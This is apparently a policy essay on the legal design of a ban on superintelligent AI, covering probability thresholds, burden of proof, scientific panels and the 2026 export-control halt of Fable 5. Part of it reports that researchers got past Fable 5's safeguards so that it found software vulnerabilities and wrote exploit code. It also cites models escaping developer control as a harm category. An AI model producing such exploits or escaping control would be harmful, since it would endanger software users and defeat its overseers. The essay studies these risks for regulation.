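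### What the panel should write down

A useful finding begins by describing which version of N5 the examiners tested, what tools and computing power it had, how many tries it got, and who the human competitors were. If the panel departed from its announced method, it should explain why, since an unexplained change helped MetLife win its case. The finding should also include results that count against its conclusion, including the nine fields in which N5 lost.

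The finding should then state a probability for something a reader could check. For example, the panel could estimate the chance that N5, on questions it had never seen, would beat experienced professionals in more than half of the fifty fields. "N5 is probably superintelligent" is too vague to check. The panel should give a number because people interpret words such as "likely" very differently. The UN's climate panel, for instance, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. The statute should set how high the probability must be before officials may order a halt.

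Dissenting members should also give numbers and reasons. Suppose eight members put the probability between 75% and 90%, and the ninth puts it at 35%. She suspects that N5 had already seen the questions in seventeen of the fields it won, and without those it would have won only twenty-four of fifty. Averaging the nine figures would hide her objection, which is useful because the examiners can test it by writing new questions for those seventeen fields and running N5 again.

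The panel should say in advance how it would respond to the new results. If N5 still won at least fifteen of the seventeen, for example, the dissenter might accept the majority's estimate, and if it won fewer than five, the majority might accept hers. A finding that clears N5 should also expire on a set date, or sooner if Northgate retrains the model, connects it to new tools or gives it much more computing power per question.

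## Burden of proof and standard of proof

Suppose, as in the example above, that a single test has flagged N5 and the panel puts the probability that it is superintelligent at 32%. Whether the responsible official should halt N5 depends on two legal rules. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the facts stay uncertain, and the standard of proof determines how sure the official must be to treat a fact as established.

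In formal hearings before US federal agencies, the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order, unless another statute provides otherwise. Without a licensing law, an agency that wanted to halt N5 would therefore have to prove its case. There is still a good argument for putting the burden on Northgate, because it has the model and the records, and would have a strong reason to produce evidence if it would lose without it. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, takes a similar view in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, saying that companies should have to ensure that they are not taking unreasonable risks.

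A legislature has to choose the burden and the standard together. If Northgate had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that N5 was not superintelligent, it would almost certainly fail, because tests are poor at showing what a model can't do. The developer of a much weaker model might fail too.

### From "more likely than not" to "beyond reasonable doubt"

In most American civil cases, a party has to show only that a fact is more likely than not, a standard lawyers call "preponderance of the evidence". Courts require "clear and convincing" evidence when a person stands to lose more than money. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), for example, the Supreme Court required it before a state could commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. Prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

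The two higher standards have no official percentages. In 1978 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, asked his colleagues to estimate them. Their answers ranged from about 60% to 75% for clear and convincing evidence and from 76% to 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a defendant's chances could depend on which judge heard the case.

If Congress did not specify a standard of proof, an agency that halted N5 after a formal hearing would probably need to find only that N5 more likely than not met the description. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), a fund manager whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred from his profession argued that so severe a penalty required clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only a preponderance of the evidence.

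### How courts review an agency's finding

The standard of proof applies to the official who makes the decision. A court reviewing that decision usually applies a more lenient test. After a formal hearing, the court looks for "substantial evidence", meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which is less than a preponderance. For most other decisions, the court applies the "arbitrary and capricious" standard used in the MetLife case, which requires the agency to have considered the relevant evidence and explained how the facts led to its decision.

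Suppose the agency finds a 60% probability that N5 qualifies, but a judge reading the same evidence would have said 40%. The judge should still uphold the halt if a reasonable official could have reached 60%. She might also have upheld a decision to clear N5. Courts are especially deferential to agencies' predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge, and much less so to their readings of statutes. The agency's factual findings will therefore usually be final, provided that it explains them better than FSOC did.

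### The probability at which to halt

Any standard of proof implies a view about which error is worse. Let *p* be the probability that N5 meets the legal description, *W* the cost of a wrongful halt and *M* the cost of a missed finding. If officials halt N5, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so their expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If they let it run, their expected loss is *p* × *M*. Halting is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to:

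*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

The law professor John Kaplan used the same reasoning for criminal trials in 1968. The table applies it to halts.

| Relative cost of the two errors | Halt when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| A wrongful halt is 19 times worse | 95% |
| A wrongful halt is 3 times worse | 75% |
| The errors are equally bad | 50% |
| A missed finding is 5 times worse | 17% |
| A missed finding is 20 times worse | 4.8% |
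| A missed finding is 100 times worse | 1% |

A "more likely than not" standard treats stopping a harmless product as exactly as bad as letting a superintelligence run. Requiring clear and convincing evidence, taken as a 75% probability, treats a wrongful halt as three times as bad. Few supporters of a ban can believe that, but a drafter could easily choose "clear and convincing" because it sounds serious.

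The difference is large in the earlier example of 1,000 models, of which 50 were superintelligent. The test flagged 45 of those and 95 of the others. If each wrongful halt counts as one unit of loss and each missed finding as twenty, halting every flagged model produces a loss of 195 units, 95 from the wrongful halts and 100 from the five misses. Under "more likely than not", officials would halt nothing based on this test, because only 32% of the flagged models are superintelligent. All 50 superintelligent systems would keep running, for a loss of 1,000 units.

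Halting all 1,000 models without testing any would result in a loss of 950 units, slightly less than the loss from halting none, because the 5% starting probability is above the 4.8% threshold. Anyone who accepts both figures should therefore favor licensing, under which each of these models stays off until it passes a test. Passing lowers a model's probability to 0.6%, which is low enough for it to run.

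### Who sets the costs, and what can go wrong

The factor of twenty is an assumption, and other defensible assumptions give very different thresholds. The US Transportation Department values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which puts the loss of the whole US population at about $4.4 quadrillion. Suppose a wrongful halt costs $10 billion, and one missed superintelligence in a thousand would kill everyone in the country. The threshold is then about 0.2%. If one in a hundred thousand would do so, the threshold is about 18%. Testing N5 can't settle which assumption is right, and computer scientists have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Congress should write the threshold into the statute as a percentage, even though it will look arbitrary.

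The rule also treats the halt as a single, final choice, but officials can reverse a halt if Northgate keeps the weights, and they can run more tests in the meantime. A 30-day hold therefore needs less evidence than a permanent ban. Destroying N5 should need much more evidence, because a model that is already switched off and locked away is much less dangerous, and deleting it mainly prevents someone from stealing or restarting it later. The Sanders–Casar bill, which provides for destruction, would be easier to defend if it required greater certainty for that step.

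Halts also do lasting damage because engineers leave, customers move to competitors, and a foreign developer may build the same system a few months later. If a rival is so close behind that stopping N5 would prevent only half the expected harm, the benefit of a correct halt falls from twenty units to ten, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 9%.

A low threshold is also easy to abuse. An agency that disliked Northgate would only have to claim a 6% probability, and almost nothing that happened afterwards could prove it wrong. If an honest agency halted forty models in a year and each had a 6% chance of qualifying, it would expect only two or three to qualify. A biased agency's poor record would therefore not stand out, and its bias could go undetected for years.

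Congress can make this harder by requiring the agency to base the figure on tests it announced in advance and on results specific to N5, since a general fear of powerful AI applies equally to every competitor. The agency should also have to treat models with similar results alike. These rules would not catch every abuse, but they would give Northgate something concrete to show a judge.

### Leaded petrol and benzene

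American courts have twice decided how much an agency must prove about a danger that science could not yet measure. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. The Clean Air Act let the agency control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Manufacturers objected that the agency had not proved that lead from petrol harmed anyone. People also took in lead from food, water and paint, and no study could cleanly separate the sources.

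In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's limits on lead in petrol by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that under a precautionary statute the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". He also reasoned that a small risk of great harm can endanger the public, as can a large risk of lesser harm. This reasoning is very close to the decision rule, since it lets the required probability fall as the harm grows. The decision looks good in hindsight. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and 1991, largely because refiners removed lead from petrol.

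Four years later the Supreme Court was stricter in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene case). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from workers exposed to far more than the old limit. OSHA relied on a general policy of treating no level of a carcinogen as safe and setting the limit as low as industry could manage.

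The Court struck the new limit down. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that OSHA first had to show that ten parts per million more likely than not posed a "significant risk". (William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had delegated too much.) Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. He did not demand scientific certainty, and he allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions.

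Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that workers would bear the risk of scientific uncertainty. OSHA's later estimate gave his objection some support. In 1987, after workers had waited nine years for the calculation, the agency restored the lower limit and estimated that a working life of exposure at ten parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per thousand workers, nearly a hundred times the risk in Stevens's example.

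Both cases let an agency act on a risk without proving the harm, so they conflict less than their outcomes suggest. But a court that followed Benzene would reject a halt based on the belief that any sufficiently large model might be superintelligent. It would want an estimate of the risk for N5 itself. Drawing on Stevens's opinion, Congress could require the agency to show that N5 more likely than not poses a significant risk of being superintelligent. The statute could define "significant" as at least a one-in-twenty chance. Lawyers and judges would keep a familiar standard of proof, and officials could still halt N5 if the estimated probability that it is superintelligent were 32%.

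### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic's June 2026 framework avoids most questions of probability. It offers legislators options that they can combine. Under the most restrained option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk and would have to show one of four violations: required reports or evaluations are missing; the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest; the evaluator had too little time or access; or the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

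An agency could prove most of these violations from ordinary documents. If an evaluator needed four weeks with N5 and Northgate allowed one, a few emails would be enough to prove it. The agency could then seek an order forbidding Northgate to deploy further models until it corrected the problem, without proving anything about what N5 can do. The developer therefore effectively bears the burden of producing a proper evaluation. The violation based on catastrophic risk is much harder to use, because the agency has to wait for someone else to find the risk, and "significant" has no numerical threshold. N5's forty-one wins would not count by themselves, since the framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research.

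Another option in the framework would require the agency to sue for any remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could get a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the framework, calls for a power to block models "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress".

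Anthropic then circulated a considerably weaker bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

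The framework had defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", so the change to "imminent" is substantial. A system with a 60% chance of causing a disaster within three years poses a material risk, but a judge could reasonably find that the risk is not imminent.

The court's role would make a halt harder still. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. In the earlier example, the judge who put the probability at 40% would now follow her own view. She would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not tell her to consider the harm that could follow if the model isn't blocked. This amounts to setting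 *M* to zero in the decision rule, which raises the threshold to 100%. A sensible judge wouldn't read the bill so literally, since its purpose is to prevent disasters. But American courts ordinarily weigh the harm of issuing an injunction against the harm of refusing it, and the draft gives no good reason to mention only the first.

Critics also argued that the bill would protect the public less than current law does. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin concluded that blocking orders would probably become harder to get. Hashim considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he praised its provisions on company security and containment failures.

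Anthropic at first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later, fuller reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the company had taken the damage thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He promised to revise the wording on state laws but offered only further dialogue on the burden of proof.

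Cimino compared the court application to how the government handles urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent, so officials should take the model down first and argue afterwards. Workplace law allows faster action than Cimino's comparison suggests. The Labor Secretary can get a temporary order against an imminent danger, lasting up to five days, without first telling the employer. A bill that copied this feature would answer part of Mowshowitz's criticism.

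Cimino also wrote that the bill would not replace export controls. That claim is hard to reconcile with a clause that bars every other agency from suspending a model. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own principles for AI legislation. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

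### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners who use it to defend software. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from both models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

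Axios reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, maintains that the company had already refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. If so, the order was less sudden than the deadline suggests, but a private request gives a company no formal chance to answer the evidence.

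The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Sacks said the result made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) countered that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

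If Anthropic's result is right, the halt prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model. The harm from a missed finding, *M*, should include only what stopping this model would avert. When *M* is small, officials need to be nearly certain before a halt is worthwhile. Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, but the government has published nothing that contradicts them.

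The letter gave few reasons. It relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, because letters of this kind do not require such a review.

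Officials have regularly used such letters to restrict chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Its legality is doubtful, because a user who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the weights, and the department's rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside export control. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger would have to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the order was arbitrary.

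The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. The company dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided whether the department had the power it used.

Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 26 June the department let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with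 US interests. His explanation describes a settlement, and other developers cannot tell from it what evidence would lead to the same order against them. Kessler nevertheless warned them that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the government's voluntary review, which puts pressure on them to take part.

The order showed that the government can stop a frontier model within hours, and a ban on superintelligence would need that speed. Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce would first have had to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Commerce would probably have lost the case over Fable 5, and rightly so, but with a more dangerous model the hearing could have taken too long.

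A statute could let the agency stop a system quickly and let the developer challenge the stop quickly, much like the provisional orders in Anthropic's framework. The agency could impose a hold on N5 at a probability of 5%, but it would have to give Northgate its evidence and written reasons within two days, and the hold would expire after 30 days unless a court confirmed it. Thirty days is enough time for the 20 business days of testing that the EU's code considers appropriate. Under this rule, the department could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June, but Anthropic would have had Amazon's report by 14 June, and a judge would have seen that Haiku 4.5 could do the same thing.

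## Separating the technical finding from the political decision

When the Commerce Department halted Fable 5, outsiders could not tell whether officials disagreed with Anthropic about the model's abilities or were willing to accept less risk. A statute can give those two judgements to different people. Scientists would report what N5 can do and how sure they are, and an official who answers to elected politicians would decide whether to halt it. Other scientists could then check the report by rerunning the tests, and voters who disagreed with the decision could vote against those politicians.

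### The Red Book and the science court

American regulators took up this division after years of fighting over saccharin, asbestos and other suspected carcinogens. Congress directed the FDA to pay for a study of how agencies judge such risks, and the National Research Council published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators call the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment, which uses the available facts to define a hazard's effects on health, from risk management, which weighs the possible responses and considers economic and political concerns. In N5's case, the fifty-field test is part of risk assessment, and Northgate's lost revenue is a question for risk management.

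The Red Book's committee rejected housing the two stages in separate organisations, though people often cite the book as a reason to do so. Moving the scientists elsewhere would make them slower to answer regulators' questions and would not supply any missing data. The committee wanted agencies to keep the stages distinct in their written reasoning and to have outside scientists review major assessments. By that standard, a ban on superintelligence doesn't strictly need an independent panel. A testing office inside the agency might be enough if it published its assessment before the official decided.

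In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a sharper split between technical findings and policy, through an institution that journalists later called a "science court" (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*). Scientists on each side of a dispute would cross-examine each other before a bench of other scientists, preferably from neighbouring fields. The judges would publish the claims both sides accepted, their findings on the contested ones, and the points on which no finding was possible. They would not recommend policy. The Ford administration set up a task force under Kantrowitz, and more than 250 people debated its plan in September 1976. Political support faded after that November's election, and the court was never tested at full scale.

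The FDA came close to holding one over the sweetener aspartame. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff (1993) describes how three scientists heard testimony from other scientists and concluded that the FDA needed more tests on brain tumours. The agency approved aspartame for some uses without waiting for those tests. She contrasts this with a less formal review of sulfites, preservatives that had killed some people with allergies. An expert panel first favoured warning labels, but decided after a public meeting that labels would not protect everyone. The FDA followed its advice to ban sulfites on fresh produce, and hardly anyone objected. Jasanoff concludes that negotiation suits regulatory science better than courtroom confrontation. The comparison is suggestive, but restaurants could stop using sulfites on salad bars fairly cheaply, whereas Northgate would fight the loss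 of N5 even if the panel had consulted it.

### Values inside the tests

Critics of the science court doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the politics of a dispute. Barry Casper, one of the critics Jurs discusses, objected that choosing which questions are significant already requires political judgement.

Philosophers have a more precise version of this objection, based on "inductive risk", the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, traces it to Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Douglas adds that the same problem arises earlier, when scientists classify their data. Her *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* gives the example of dioxin studies in which pathologists who examined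 the same rat liver slides at different times counted different numbers of tumours.

N5's examiners would also face borderline cases. One examiner might accept a tax law answer that another considers incomplete. If they counted every doubtful answer as wrong, N5's wins might fall from forty-one to twenty-three, which is no longer "most" of fifty. Examiners have reason to grade generously if they fear missing a superintelligent system, or strictly if they fear causing a wrongful halt.

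Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others act on them. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist must still decide whether the evidence for the probability is good enough. Isaac Levi argued instead that scientists should apply shared standards of inference and ignore the social consequences. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, contends that nobody has refuted Jeffrey or Levi, and that only decisions about how to act require value judgements. Douglas answers that scientists speak with authority and know that others will act on their words, so they have a duty not to be careless about the consequences.

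A legislature doesn't have to settle this debate. If the panel reports a probability and Congress sets the threshold for a halt, Congress rather than the scientists makes the largest value judgement. Testers can deal with doubtful answers by reporting both totals, forty-one and twenty-three. They can't report every alternative for every choice, since nobody will run the test on all possible sets of fifty fields. The Red Book recommended written guidelines for such choices, to settle in advance how assessors should bridge gaps in the evidence. The National Research Council's *Sustainability and the U.S. EPA* (2011) notes that the guidelines were also meant to prevent people from manipulating the results.

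An AI agency could adopt rules on the choice of fields, computing power and doubtful answers before Northgate finished training N5. The rules would still contain value judgements, but an accountable official would have signed them without knowing which company they would hurt. They would also help with a problem Jasanoff found in disputes over carcinogens, where each party drew the boundary between science and policy to suit its interests. Northgate, for example, would probably call the meaning of "most" a scientific question if it expected a friendly panel, and a political one if it had friends in Congress.

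### Three ways to connect a finding to a halt

A statute can let the official ignore the panel's finding, require her to act on it, or require her to act unless a political body votes otherwise.

When the finding is only advice, Northgate has less reason to pressure the scientists, because it can lobby the official instead. The scientists can report an inconclusive probability, such as 60%, without feeling personally responsible for closing a company. But an official who fears blame may press them for an answer that makes the choice for her, and one who would rather do nothing can treat any disagreement among them as a reason to wait. S. 2938 is an extreme case, since Congress itself would have to decide.

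The panel's finding could compel a halt, much as health officials' scientific findings partly bind the drug-enforcement agency in US drug scheduling. The pressure would then move to the panel. If the panel is split five to four, Northgate needs to change only one member's mind. Members also know which estimates will trigger a halt. Suppose the law orders a halt at 5% and a member's honest estimate is 6%. If she thinks the halt would be a disaster for the country, she may write 4%, and nobody could prove that she had deliberately lowered her estimate. She would then have made a political decision that voters can't see, because it is presented as a technical finding.

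An override relieves some of this pressure. A member who considers a halt unwise can report her true estimate of 6%, knowing that politicians can still let N5 run. Congress used a similar arrangement to close military bases. Independent commissions drew up lists of bases, and once the administration had approved a list, it took effect unless Congress rejected the entire list. Congress let all five lists stand between 1988 and 2005, and its members could tell angry voters that the commission had chosen the bases. But most members of Congress had agreed beforehand that some bases should close, and there may be no such agreement about N5.

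The override should apply only to the decision to halt. If Congress wants N5 to run because China is about to build something similar, it can vote for that openly, without declaring that N5 is less capable than the tests showed. The override would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel executive decisions by a vote of one house. A president who supported the halt could usually protect it with a veto.

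### The endangerment finding

Under the Clean Air Act, a finding can compel action. The head of the EPA must set emission standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, "in his judgment", contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress adopted that wording in 1977, the year after the leaded petrol case, to make clear that the agency could act before it had proof of harm.

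In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. It argued that it lacked the authority, and that even if it had the authority, regulating would be unwise because it could interfere with the president's voluntary programmes and with foreign negotiations. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that the EPA's policy reasons were irrelevant. The agency could decline to regulate only if it found that the gases do not contribute to climate change, or reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they do.

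The ruling gave people a reason to fight over the finding itself. In December 2007 EPA officials emailed a draft to the White House, but staff there refused to open the message. The EPA did not issue the finding until December 2009, under a new president and 32 months after the Court's decision. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2012 and agreed that the EPA was right not to consider the costs of regulation when judging the danger.

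The next serious attack on the finding came from inside the government. In 2025 the Energy Department recruited five outside scientists to write a critique of mainstream climate science, and that August the EPA relied on their report when it proposed to withdraw the finding. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, a federal court declared in January 2026 that the group had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views.

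The EPA withdrew the finding the following month anyway. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, report that the final version relied on legal arguments and did not attack the science. The agency now holds that the Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, and that new American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone. The withdrawal applies to vehicles, and similar findings support the rules for power plants and for oil and gas. Health groups, environmental groups and 24 states have sued. Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation, complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that by mid-August the appeals court had not yet set a timetable for the main arguments.

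The finding lasted 16 years, including the whole of President Trump's first term, so a legal duty tied to a scientific judgement can restrain a government that dislikes the result. The EPA relied on legal arguments in the end, which also suggests that the scientific record was hard to attack. But officials could still delay the finding, look for more agreeable experts and reinterpret the statute. The EPA's head makes the finding as well as writing the rules that follow, so nobody independent could force him to start. An independent panel that could publish its own finding on N5 would at least stop officials from blocking the finding by leaving an email unopened.

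### Emergency declarations at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization uses the advisory arrangement. Under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, a committee of outside experts advises on whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", and the Director-General decides whether to declare one. A declaration lets the Director-General issue non-binding recommendations to governments.

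The committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because they could only choose yes or no, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare one. WHO counted 581 confirmed cases on 23 January and 7,818 a week later, when the committee agreed and he made the declaration. An independent review concluded in 2021 that he could have declared the emergency on 22 January. It also found that most countries did little during February even after the declaration, so the week's delay probably mattered less than the weak response.

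Tedros treated a divided committee differently in 2022. In June the committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox. When it met again in July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Tedros declared the emergency on 23 July, by which time more than 16,000 people in 75 countries had caught the disease. It was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency without the committee's support.

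His legal powers were the same in both years, so an advisory system depends heavily on the courage of whoever receives the advice. Overruling nine experts was also relatively easy, because the declaration didn't close any company or bind any government. An American official who halted N5 against her panel's advice would have to defend that choice in court, where the panel's majority would be Northgate's best witnesses.

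Governments revised the regulations in 2024, and the revisions took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States rejected them. The revisions add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General also declares after hearing the committee. This does little to address the concern of the members who hesitated in January 2020, because they had wanted a level below a full emergency.

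In AI legislation, the 30-day hold described earlier could be that milder step. The panel's finding could trigger it automatically, so a reluctant official could not prevent it. A longer halt would follow if the courts confirmed it and Congress did not vote to let N5 run. The scientists would be responsible for a number and a short pause, and politicians would have to answer publicly for letting a flagged system operate.

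### Who would certify consensus and public support?

The Statement on Superintelligence poses a harder version of this problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in October 2025, and more than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement, which Sen. Sanders's data-centre moratorium bill quotes, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It leaves out who would certify that these two conditions have been met, which is reasonable in a one-sentence appeal but would be a serious gap in a statute.

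An official could not certify a scientific consensus just by testing N5, because the consensus has to cover systems that nobody has built yet. She could commission a survey, but the result would depend on whom she counted as a scientist. Suppose 90% of researchers at AI companies and 50% of other researchers believed that superintelligence would be safe. Overall agreement would be 80% if three-quarters of those surveyed worked for the companies, but 60% if only a quarter did. At present, she would find no such consensus under any sensible definition of a scientist. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

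A scientific academy would be a better certifier than a survey, because it could explain why researchers disagree and whether new evidence had answered the objections. It should report the remaining probability of disaster and let politicians decide whether that is low enough, since deciding what counts as "safely" is a value judgement, as it is for any other threshold. With a ban in force, every company that wanted to build superintelligence would gain from a finding that it was safe, so the academy's members would need protection mainly from industry pressure.

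Scientists have no special ability to certify public support. Opinion polls are quick, but their results shift with the wording, and people may answer without much thought. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has proposed a new kind of science court that could help. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she describes a randomly selected jury of citizens who would hear scientists argue for two policies and choose between them. Such a jury would be better informed than poll respondents, but a few dozen Americans could hardly consent on behalf of everyone else a superintelligence might affect.

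In the United States, Congress is the natural body to certify public support, and lifting a statutory ban would normally require its vote anyway. But one Congress can't bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the ban without waiting for either condition. Drafters could still require the academy to publish its assessment every year, so that members voting to lift the ban early would have the scientists' latest estimate of the risk.

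## Deadlines and what happens when no decision is made

An agency has several reasons to put off a decision about N5. If it orders a halt, Northgate will sue and its customers will complain. If it keeps studying the model, nothing visible happens. Better evidence also seems always a few months away. Even with unusually deep access to Anthropic in October 2026, METR reported significant uncertainty among both its own researchers and Anthropic's. An official who would rather wait can therefore usually justify the delay.

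Letting N5 run while officials study it is a choice, and its expected harm can be compared with that of a halt. In the earlier example, the probability that N5 is superintelligent is 32%, and a missed finding does twenty times as much harm as a wrongful halt. If the harm from a missed finding built up evenly over five years, six more months of study would have an expected harm of 0.64 units, where one unit is the harm from a wrongful halt. Halting N5 immediately would have an expected harm of 0.68 units. Waiting would therefore have almost as much expected harm as halting, and the officials would still have to decide after the six months.

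### How far AI moves during a review

Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about 3.2-fold during a six-month review and 10-fold during a year-long one. The best public models would go from 27 hours to 86 hours (about two working weeks) in six months, and to 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) in a year. Allowing for the 10% margin in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, growth over a year would be between 8-fold and 13-fold.

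This does not mean that the risk grows tenfold in a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its figures on more than a hundred software tasks, and a model's horizon could triple without making it any better at escaping human control. A small increase could also be the one that matters, if it let a model finish a dangerous project that it previously abandoned halfway. Naam adds that between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's models could handle in the company's own work grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

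N5 also stays the same during the review unless Northgate changes it, but Northgate and its competitors become able to build more capable models. After a year-long review, the agency might have a careful finding about a model nobody uses any more and no finding about its successor.

### Deadlines and lawsuits

Congress often responds to slow agencies by writing a deadline into the statute. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up its testing programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. But agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines (Mastrodimos, 2023), and Bertelli and Doherty (2019) point out in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that some required rules never appear.

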